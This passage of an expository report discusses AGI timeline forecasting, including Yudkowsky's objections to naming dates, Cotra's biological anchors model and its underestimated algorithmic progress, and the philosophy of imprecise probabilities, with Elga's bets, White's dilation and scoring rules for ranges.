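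Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but knew almost nothing about the other two, and further work on the retina would not have helped. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons obviously use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find it plausible to compare their computation only because they know less about it.

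Yudkowsky writes that Moravec's estimate of 2010 was almost entirely irrelevant, and that the correct answer at the time was "I don't know." He doesn't think Moravec should have given a wider range around 2010 instead, because nothing in the argument made 2010 the middle of the range.

Commenters on the dialogue dispute that Moravec made this forecast. They quote a passage in which he expected a humanlike computer to be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. They also quote a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If 2028 was his date for the machines themselves, he is an odd standard example of a failed forecast, because that year is still ahead and many people now expect AGI around then.

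Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defends even the earlier date in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He compares Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 with what most people believed in 1988, that human-level AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Karnofsky's own median when he wrote the reply was around 2060, and compared with that, he found Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build. He thought it should impress Yudkowsky even more, since Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner.

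Yudkowsky wants to know from a forecast when AGI will come, so for him an error of 15 years is a failure. Karnofsky wants to use a forecast to decide whether to start preparing. Someone who started in 1988 because of Moravec's forecast would have been early but working on a real problem.

### Anchors, caveats and two years' warning

Yudkowsky's first reason for not voicing a number is that a bad number influences people's thinking even after they discount it. His example is an anonymous estimate from around 2006 that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. People who distrust the figure may still centre a wide distribution on it and adjust from there. Yudkowsky thinks they should discard it, because it should not influence them at all.

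Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters' numbers come from what sounds reasonable rather than from their arguments. He cites **Platt's law**, a half-joking rule credited to Charles Platt, which holds that AI forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge referred to it in a 1993 speech, and in the abstract he predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Open Philanthropy's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, which was also thirty years away at the time.

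The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Karnofsky thought the trend in a collection of past forecasts would put a forecast made in 2020 more than 30 years out, and a commenter on his reply fitted the line and agreed. When the commenter dropped every prediction later than 2100, an admittedly arbitrary cutoff, the law fitted better and the median forecast was 25 years away. Karnofsky adds that his own median was 40 years after reading the report, while others who used its analysis had medians of 15 years or less. Thirty-year forecasts can also be right, as those made in 2000 will be if AGI arrives in 2030. But their accuracy would be little evidence of good reasoning if people had also said "thirty years" in 1980 and 2020.

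His second reason is that caveats can make a bad number more persuasive. He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law is true, nobody has any idea what today's minimum is. An analyst could still estimate it in three ways, put a wide interval around each estimate, combine them and announce a date. The date would be worthless, but a reader who had worked through the intervals would probably trust it more than a bare guess. People would still know from the law that they had a serious problem that was getting worse.

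The third reason is Yudkowsky's view that people can foresee that some technologies, including AGI, will come, but can almost never foresee when until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. Some people predicted heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but nobody predicted that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years before each, he says, some people were calling it fifty years away, while others had been calling it imminent for decades. Similarly, a person could have warned of a pandemic for years without knowing that one would start in November 2019. He advises anyone without special knowledge of AI research to adopt a general policy that doesn't depend on more than two years' warning.

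These examples are a better argument against naming an exact year than against giving a probability. A forecaster who gives AGI a 42% chance by 2035 doesn't claim to know the year. Yudkowsky replies that a model able to produce even the median of a broad distribution should also produce bold, checkable predictions about the near future. That is a fair demand of someone who claims to have an accurate model of the world, but less fair to someone who has no model and offers 42% as the kind of admittedly intuitive probability that Yudkowsky himself allows.

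### How Cotra reached 2052

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Yudkowsky was attacking, is the best test of his advice because it gives detailed numbers that can now be compared with six years of data. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced the report, usually called the *biological anchors* report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she asked for feedback and warned that it might contain errors.

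Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would make world output grow about ten times as fast as it does now. She first asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Training adjusts a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, until it performs well on examples. The computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

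Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology as anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Another was all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems during evolution. For her main anchors, she started with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how many training examples it would need. That number depends partly on how far ahead the AI must plan, so she made separate estimates for seconds, weeks and years. As Epoch AI explains, she divided 90% of her credence among the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

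She then forecast how much computation the best-funded project could afford each year. The amount depends on how much companies will spend, how fast the price of computation falls, and how fast researchers find algorithmic improvements, which get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the growth rates gives the growth of **effective compute**. Her probability for any year was the credence she had given to requirements a project could afford by then.

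In his review *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander reports that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra treated these as rough central estimates. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because money can't immediately buy suitable data and testing, and too pessimistic about the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found a quite different route by then.

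Karnofsky emphasised the second of these points, arguing in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and in his reply to Yudkowsky that the report is most useful as a soft upper bound. If brute force would work with enough computation, then by the time a project can afford it, somebody will have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. A paradigm shift would bring the date forward, but the bound would still hold. Yudkowsky had answered that the brute-force method probably wouldn't work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to this method probably would work, given decades to refine it.

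### The growth rate that was too low

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. By then most of the people he follows expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in such models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

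She was close on spending and prices, so she more or less foresaw the huge investment in data centres. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3.0.

Cotra's 1.3 came partly from data, mainly a study of six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. The computation needed to match the earliest system's performance halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because researchers had aimed directly at that benchmark, which they couldn't do with transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have raised the rate instead. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements,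 and matching a 2012 image system was an easy task by the standards of frontier AI.

A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, roughly the increase Alexander has in mind. If growth is steady from 2020, the number of years needed is log(10¹²) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Cotra's total growth factor of 3.6 a year includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 for everything else. The measured factor for everything else was 3.6, which matches Cotra's total only by coincidence.

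| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to a trillionfold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms at the 1.7 in her source | 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms at the measured 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All measured | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The dates are only illustrative, since Cotra spread her probability over many possible requirements. But correcting the estimate for algorithms alone removes more than eight of the ten years. Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the result was about 2030.

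Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. Alexander has shown that some of Cotra's inputs were wrong, but he judges her date by comparing it with what informed people now believe, and they could be wrong too. Her threshold was also demanding, so a person could expect AGI around 2030 and still think that tenfold economic growth will take until the 2040s.

### Whether the number misled people

In support of Yudkowsky's view, the report did influence funders. Karnofsky called its method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. Cotra gave less than 10% to dates as early as today's median, and a funder who relied on that figure would have put most of their effort into plans that assumed decades remained. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other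 main part of the model. She was honest about this, but she did not widen her distribution to account for it, so readers could take her 10% for 2031 as a full statement of her doubt even though it left much of that doubt out.

Karnofsky's point about bounds is a partial defence. Someone who read 2052 as a date by which transformative AI would probably have arrived has no reason to feel misled by evidence for 2030. He says that people who expect AGI soon for unrelated reasons shouldn't change their minds because of the report. But an upper bound can't justify assigning a low probability to early dates, as Cotra's distribution did.

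Whether the number did harm also depends on what its readers would have believed without it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue thought the report was most useful for people who expected AGI in 2100 or later and needed a respectable argument for an earlier date. A median of 2052 was an improvement for them, but it would have hurt someone who already expected AGI in 2035 and adopted a later date out of deference. Karnofsky was thinking of the first group and suspected that Yudkowsky mostly met people in the second.

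Alexander draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Because Cotra wrote down every input, critics could find the bad one and replace it, which they could not have done if an adviser had said only "a few decades". The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the model's result depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms had very little support. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used a fixed number for that rate instead of a distribution. Crox later replaced the rates and got a new date.

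Yudkowsky's own dialogue supports Alexander here, because Yudkowsky could attack the weakest input in Cotra's model only because she had put a number on it. When the Open Philanthropy character says that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, the Eliezer character says he had been wondering which adjustable input produced the suspiciously familiar thirty years. He then applies the rate to the past, where it implies that researchers using only 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. He finds this absurd. In the comments, Cotra defended a version of the claim in which a well-funded team also gets several years to work on the problem, and said such a team would have needed "significantly more" computation to reach AlphaGo's level several years earlier.

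It is still easier to repair a model after seeing its answer. Suppose Cotra had used 3.0 in 2020 and got a median in the early 2030s. Most of her readers would have thought this wild, and she might have felt pressure to revisit her other inputs until the date seemed more sensible. Nobody can show that this would have happened, but Platt's law suggests it could have, and being open about the inputs doesn't rule it out.

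### Whether the paradigm shifted

Yudkowsky also rejected Cotra's method because he expected researchers to find new ways of building AI that would make calculations based on the methods of 2020 useless. Alexander judged that no such shift had come by early 2026. Companies were still training large neural networks, and more computation still improved them fairly predictably. The largest change was *test-time compute*, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Around 2024 it brought a jump in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, but Alexander considers this change too small to be the shift Yudkowsky predicted.

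He still credits Yudkowsky with getting the direction of the forecast right. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to reach AGI, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AGI should come before then either way. Existing methods then improved faster than expected, which also points to AGI before the 2050s.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied to Alexander in 2026 that test-time compute was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because it altered how much ability companies could get from a given amount of training. They also objected to Alexander's claim that the strangest anchors did no harm, since the highest and lowest cancel out and dropping them barely changes the result. Most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems seem to have little to do with how humans became intelligent.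 The defenders argued that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, one should trust it less in the middle too, even when the average looks sensible. Alexander allows that the average may have come out well by luck.

The dialogue gives Yudkowsky's defenders some support. In it, he wrote that even a small shift *within* deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) would overturn Cotra's calculations if it made costs halve faster than every two years. Better algorithms have since cut costs by about two-thirds every year. But Crox got a date that Alexander finds plausible by changing only the growth rates, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that the entire model should be thrown out. Since Yudkowsky gave no probability for a paradigm shift by 2026 and no test for what would count as one, people can still argue either way about whether he was right.

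### Scoring an unspoken forecast

The most obvious drawback of not giving a number is that the forecast can't be scored. Cotra's 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031 will get a Brier score of 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it does not. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" can't be scored for 2031, because it is compatible with almost any probability for that year. Karnofsky tried to work out Yudkowsky's median from the dialogue and could say only that it lay between 2025 and 2040. People will remember that Yudkowsky expected AGI early if it arrives in 2029, but his admirers could also claim he was right if it arrives in 2041, since that is still before 2050.

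Yudkowsky has stated odds at least once. According to Alexander, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. A 50% forecast earns the same score whatever happens, so this one will reveal little about his skill on its own.

Yudkowsky's early forecasts also provide an argument against his later silence, because a person who never names a date loses a chance to notice their own bad reasoning. In 1999, at 19, he wrote that the most realistic date for AI to transform the world was 2020, and around that time he spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He now thinks he reasoned badly about these dates. But he is glad he was willing to be "plainly and simply wrong", because he noticed the mistake, and he might have missed it if he had given a dignified wide distribution.

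Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's worries about listeners could write her probabilities down, seal them, and let others score them later. Nobody would defer to her numbers in the meantime, and she couldn't change them afterwards. Sealing the numbers would not help with his other worry, that her own thinking will get worse once she has a figure in her head. It would also leave the minister with nothing to question until the outcome was known.

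## The case for a range of probabilities

A forecaster who has read everything about AI may still have no reason to choose a probability of 42% over 35% or 50%. More thought won't help if the evidence doesn't support one number over the others. Some philosophers and statisticians say she should instead hold a range, such as 30% to 60%, without favoring any figure within it.

Philosophers call a range of probabilities an imprecise credence. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a version of the idea in 1974, and the statistician Peter Walley popularized the name with a 1991 book. The philosopher James Joyce calls such credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

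One of the best examples comes from an opponent of ranges, Adam Elga. In Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. You have no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to work from as you would with a die. Elga grants that a better brain or a faster computer wouldn't seem to help, and that a range such as 10% to 80% is a natural answer, but he argues that a perfectly rational person would never give one.

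### A committee of distributions

Formally, an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns one number to every claim and obeys the usual rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in your head whose members each have exact opinions but disagree with one another. The lowest number any member gives a claim is its **lower probability**, and the highest is its **upper probability**.

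The even spread, the logarithmic spread and Laplace's rule could form such a committee. Under them, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 9%, 48% and 11%, respectively. Someone with no reason to choose between them can keep all three, which gives her a lower probability of 9% and an upper probability of 48%. Levi would also include every weighted average of the three, and so every probability from 9% to 48%.

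When she learns something, each member updates separately. If 2030 ends without AGI, the three members' probabilities for 2035 fall to about 5%, 25% and 6%, and her range becomes 5% to 25%.

Walley interprets the two ends of the range as prices. The trader in the earlier example will buy the $1 ticket on AGI by 2035 at $0.30 or less, sell it at $0.60 or more, and do neither in between. Her lower probability, 0.30, is the highest price at which she will buy, and her upper probability, 0.60, is the lowest price at which she will sell. De Finetti required the two prices to be equal.

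Selling a ticket on a claim is the same as buying one on its opposite. Selling the AGI ticket for $0.60 gains her $0.60 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 and loses her $0.40 if it does. Buying a ticket on "no AGI by 2035" for $0.40 has the same results. So her upper probability for any claim is 1 minus her lower probability for its opposite.

A gap between someone's buying and selling prices for a bet doesn't always come from ignorance. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (2019) uses a model from horse racing to explain why a bookmaker with an exact credence will still sell above it, to cover costs and make a profit. The prices are therefore a good guide to someone's credences only if she has no reason other than ignorance to stay out of the market.

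The gap does let the trader suspend judgement in a way that someone with exact credences can't. Whatever the ticket's price, a person with one credence must regard either buying or selling it as at least a fair deal. At $0.45, the trader can decline both.

### How a range differs from a wide distribution

Kokotajlo's distribution is wide, but it still has a single median, 2030. It also gives an exact chance of arrival by any date you care to name. A forecaster with an imprecise credence has several distributions, each of which may be as wide as Kokotajlo's, and several medians. Here is an invented committee of three, whose second member is the forecaster from the start of the report:

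| Member | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% | 2033 |
| Second | 42% | 54% | 2038 |
| Third | 30% | 42% | 2046 |

A forecaster who holds all three can say that AGI is more likely than not by 2050, because all three put the chance above 50%. She can't say whether it is more likely than not by 2040. This isn't the same as thinking the chances are even, which would require all three to put the chance at exactly 50%.

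The set also includes information that its ranges leave out. Her range is 30% to 60% for 2035 and 42% to 70% for 2040. Every member of the set gives the later date a higher chance, so she can say that it is more likely. A listener who heard only the ranges might think she could not, because they overlap.

Yudkowsky is right that in Ellsberg's urn, new evidence would shift a credence in black more easily than one in red, but this gives no reason to prefer a bet on red today if one simply wants to win as often as possible. With an imprecise credence, red has probability 1/3 while black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and someone who dislikes unknown odds can act on that difference.

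This works only if the chooser's belief is just the range, with no exact credence in black underlying it. If she had an exact credence that she couldn't identify by introspection, her picks would fit it, but no single number fits them.

A person's range of probabilities can be wide because her evidence conflicts, even when she has plenty of it, so the width does not measure how little evidence she has. For example, one witness might give her good evidence that a coin favours heads, while an equally reliable witness gives her good evidence that it favours tails.

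### DiGiovanni's comments on *AI 2027*

Anthony DiGiovanni applied the idea to timelines in a discussion of the forecast behind *AI 2027*. He imagines building a model and wondering what median to give one of its inputs. Both 40 and 50 feel about right. He can find some reasons for each but can't tell which are stronger, and when he tries to weigh them, he only finds further reasons for weighing them differently. In that case, he says, he would include every value from 40 to 50 rather than pick one.

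He still thinks some estimates are more reasonable than others. If he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as his median for AGI, he would trust his sense that AI is moving too fast for 2060 to be reasonable. He trusts that sense only to the extent that it reflects a lot of reading about timelines and some cautious projections. Someone new to the subject who just felt 2060 was too far off would not have that justification.

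DiGiovanni argues that a forecaster's sense that 40% is a better estimate than 50% deserves trust if the process that produced it tends to be accurate to that degree of precision. Forecasters have had little feedback on AGI itself, as opposed to narrower AI, and well-informed people keep disagreeing. Successful forecasters in other fields have shown that people can be precise about some questions, but DiGiovanni thinks it is very unclear how far this applies to AGI. He would widen the range of probabilities gradually as events become less like anything that has happened before.

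One of the forecast's authors agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely and expected disagreement to continue. He still thought the work was valuable because it gave people a fairly comprehensive framework for thinking about timelines and set out the authors' reasoning more openly than prose would. DiGiovanni welcomed the openness but replied that if the authors' beliefs ought to be imprecise, publishing an imprecise forecast would be more transparent, and such a forecast can still use numbers.

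Another participant objected that nothing in the argument was specific to AI. He said DiGiovanni seemed to oppose giving medians for any unprecedented event, although forecasters had done reasonably well as they moved to less and less familiar questions. The participant conceded that AI might be the most unprecedented event anyone had tried to predict. He also complained that a range of probabilities is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number. DiGiovanni insisted on the word "probabilistic" because he had often seen people hear "imprecise" and conclude that he can't call anything more likely than anything else.

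The author and DiGiovanni agreed more than they seemed to. Both thought the inputs were uncertain and wanted them written down. They disagreed about whether the published median should be one date or several, which matters most to readers who plan around the median and skip the explanation. DiGiovanni admitted he had no exact rule for how much precision is too much, so two people following his advice could publish quite different ranges.

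### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn has a related proposal for people who put questions to experts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, he imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

Lohn uses **belief** in a technical sense, to mean the strength of the evidence for a claim. **Plausibility** is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank and the other four could all have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, here the three unseen sides. If you judged only by the sides you have seen, you would give a single probability of 1/3 instead of this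 range.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose an adviser answers those two questions with 0.2 and 0.3 for AGI by 2035. Her belief is 0.2, its plausibility is 0.7 (1 minus 0.3), and the 0.5 between them is ignorance, which she would not have mentioned if asked only for a probability.

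Both measures come from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory and are closely related to sets of probabilities. Any belief measure of this kind is also the lower probability of some such set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. Lohn warns that the two measures can stop being bounds on a probability when an analyst combines conflicting expert judgments.

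His brief is about AI catastrophes, and its main example is a study in which one group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could, in principle, agree about the evidence *for* extinction:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
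| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these figures, the groups disagree only about the case against extinction and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for extinction. Nobody can tell from 25% and 0.1% alone which of these they disagreed about.

Lohn calculates the probabilities in the last column by dividing the evidence in favour by the total evidence, which leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead would put the sceptics at 25% and the concerned group at 50%, reducing a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one. Turning ignorance into a probability requires an assumption, as it did with dates.

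Lohn also works through an example that combines the judgments of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining probability reflects only ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. The chance that neither expert's evidence is informative is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so the combined belief is 0.32.

The result is very different if the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence *against* a catastrophe. Agreement that it will happen gets weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and agreement that it won't gets 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04, for both belief and plausibility. Ronald Yager's rival rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility 0.32. The same two opening statements can produce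 a belief of 0.32 or 0.03, depending partly on whether the remainders are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, which people rarely ask.

Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong. Suppose one expert puts 99% on AGI before 2030 and 1% on 2030 to 2050, while another puts 99% on AGI after 2050 and 1% on 2030 to 2050. The middle period is the only one both experts consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. Yager's rule assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, which seems much more sensible. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and that no rule is right for every case. He also grants that experts who state the strength of their evidence are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice at this than at stating probabilities.

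### Choosing with a range

A person with one credence can calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. She then picks the highest. A person with a range gets a different expected value from each committee member, and the members may favour different options. Suppose a funder with a range of 30% to 60% for AGI by 2035 has four ways to spend a budget, with invented payoffs:

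| Option | Payoff if AGI by 2035 | Payoff if not | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Long-term research | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Mixed portfolio | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave it in the bank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

**Maximality**, a rule that Walley favoured, rejects an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. It rejects the bank, since the crash programme is worth at least 3 to everyone. It permits the other three, because members disagree about which of any two is better.

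Levi's rule, **E-admissibility**, permits an option only if at least one member thinks it the best of all. Members above 50% choose the crash programme and members below 50% choose long-term research. At exactly 50% those two are worth 5 each, so no member ever puts the mixed portfolio first, and Levi's rule rejects it. (His full theory allows further tests to choose among the options that pass.)

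The third rule ranks options by their **worst-case expected value**, the lowest expected value under any member. This is 3 for the crash programme, 4 for long-term research, 4.5 for the mixed portfolio and 2 for the bank, so the rule selects the mixed portfolio, which Levi's rule excludes. It also explains why people usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black with Ellsberg's urn, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 under every member, but the probability for black could be as low as 0. "Black or yellow" always has probability 2/3, while "red or yellow" could have as little as 1/3.

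A range alone doesn't tell the funder what to do. Maximality and E-admissibility often leave her with incomplete preferences, meaning she can't rank one option above another or call them equally good. The worst-case rule nearly always gives an answer, but only by evaluating each option with the probability in her range that is least favorable to it. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise credences and has applied such rules to climate policy, concludes that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult. Critics see this as a defect in the theory. Its defenders reply that the decision really is difficult, and that a method which always gives a clear answer obscures the difficulty.

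### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no rule for choosing with a range is acceptable. He imagines two bets on some claim *H*, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise.

Someone offers you bet A and, right after you accept or refuse it, offers you bet B. You know this in advance, you learn nothing about *H* in between, and you care only about money. If you take both bets, you are sure to gain $5. You don't have to take both, since someone confident of rain does better with B alone. But Elga thinks it is plainly irrational to refuse both.

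No one with an exact credence will decline both bets. If the credence is *p*, A is worth 15 − 25*p*, so it is attractive whenever *p* is below 60%. B is worth 25*p* − 10, so it is attractive whenever *p* is above 40%. At least one of the bets is therefore attractive at every credence. But if your range is 10% to 80%, A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality and E-admissibility, you may decline A and then decline B.

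A defender of ranges might adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint. The midpoint of 10% to 80% is 45%, so under this rule you would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if *H* is true. Elga replies that evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify a maximum price of exactly $45.

Elga then considers rules that connect one choice to the next. Under one rule, refusing A narrows your range to 60% to 80%, which makes you accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain, though you have learned nothing about the weather. Under another rule, refusing A commits you to a plan to accept B. Elga responds by comparing two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, is deciding whether to accept B. In one she has just refused A, and in the other she was never offered it. B has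 the same consequences for her in both, so he thinks she can't be rationally required to accept it in only one of them. If she minds breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which contradicts his description of her.

Levi had already accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. He saw no obligation to use the same member's opinion in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga asks too much of a rational person, and that a rule may permit her to refuse both bets. This reply is easier to accept because the problem arises only when you decide on each bet separately. If you choose among all four combinations at once, every committee member values taking both bets at $5 and taking neither at $0, so all three rules forbid you to take neither.

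That is still a problem for a funder. Over two years she might turn down one project that would succeed if AGI comes early and another that would succeed if it comes late, even though funding both would have done good either way. If she notices the pattern, she can review her grants together, but then she has to treat her earlier decisions as relevant to the current one, which Elga says Sally has no reason to do.

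Elga's argument also had a gap. Some rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, as Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich independently pointed out. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule is one of them. Under that rule, you first work out what you would do about B. If you have accepted A, holding it alone could be worth as little as −$5, so you will accept B too, which guarantees you $5. If you have refused A, B alone could be worth as little as −$7.50, so you will refuse B too and end with nothing. Since $5 is better than nothing, you accept A.

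People who plan around AI and other large risks still disagree about whether credences should be exact. Grilo (2026) reposted Elga's paper that July and strongly agreed that they should be. But after Elga's concession, the argument can no longer establish that every rule for ranges fails, so a critic of ranges has to show that the surviving rule has worse faults.

### White's painted coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a case that reveals such a fault. A friend knows whether some claim *X* is true, and you know nothing about it. She paints over the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. She then writes whichever is true, "*X*" or "not *X*", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "*X*" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

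Before looking at the coin, everyone should give heads a probability of 50%. Suppose a committee member's credence in *X* is *x*. The coin shows "*X*" if it lands heads and *X* is true, which has probability *x*/2, or if it lands tails and *X* is false, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. These add up to one half, so after seeing "*X*", the member's credence in heads is *x*/2 divided by 1/2, which is *x*. Since you know nothing about *X*, your members' values for *x* run from 0 to 1, and so does your new credence in heads.

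If the coin had shown "not *X*" instead, each member would have moved to 1 − *x*, and your range would again be 0 to 1. You started with an exact credence based on excellent evidence, and you know before the toss that you will lose it whatever you see. Theorists call this *dilation*. White objects that if you know what your credence will be, you should adopt it now, yet it would be mad to think before the toss that a fair coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

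Defenders reply that each committee member updates reasonably. Someone nearly sure of *X* should take "*X*" facing up as strong evidence of heads, and someone who nearly rules *X* out should take it as strong evidence of tails. Each member's present credence in heads is also the average of the credences that member expects to have later. Members of a real committee who disagreed about *X* would unsurprisingly disagree about the coin after seeing it. The two possible end states also differ, even though both give heads a range of 0 to 1, because every member is certain that "*X*" is facing up in one and that it isn't in the other.

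This answers the charge of irrationality fairly well, but the practical problem remains. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails before you look at the coin. Its expected value is $2.50 under every member of the set. If you look first, the worst case becomes a sure loss of $10, so you should refuse under the worst-case rule. Since you can foresee this, you should pay up to $2.50 *not* to look. Elga mentions in his correction that the rule that escapes his two bets sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

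Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose researchers announce that a model has carried out a month-long project on its own. One committee member thinks such projects are the last obstacle to AGI and moves her date much earlier. Another thinks the result shows that companies are training for the wrong skills, and moves hers later. The forecaster's range widens, and it might have widened after news of a failure too. It would be absurd for the forecaster to stop reading about AI for that reason, so she should not follow the worst-case rule everywhere.

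### Scoring a range

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, like Brier's, it gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who states her actual credence. It is hard to see how to extend Brier's formula to a range of 30% to 60%, and three obvious attempts fail:

- Scoring the end that did worse gives 0.49 if AGI arrives by 2035 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who just says 45% gets 0.30 and 0.20, so she does better either way, and nobody would ever report a range.
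- Scoring the end that did better gives 0.16 and 0.09. But a forecaster who says "0% to 100%" about everything gets a perfect 0 every time.
- Scoring the midpoint gives the range exactly the same score as 45%, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range honestly.

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule for ranges can be strictly proper if it gives a single number as the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious failing. Later writers have looked for weaker properties that a score for ranges could satisfy, and one argues that the problem affects only some kinds of imprecise belief.

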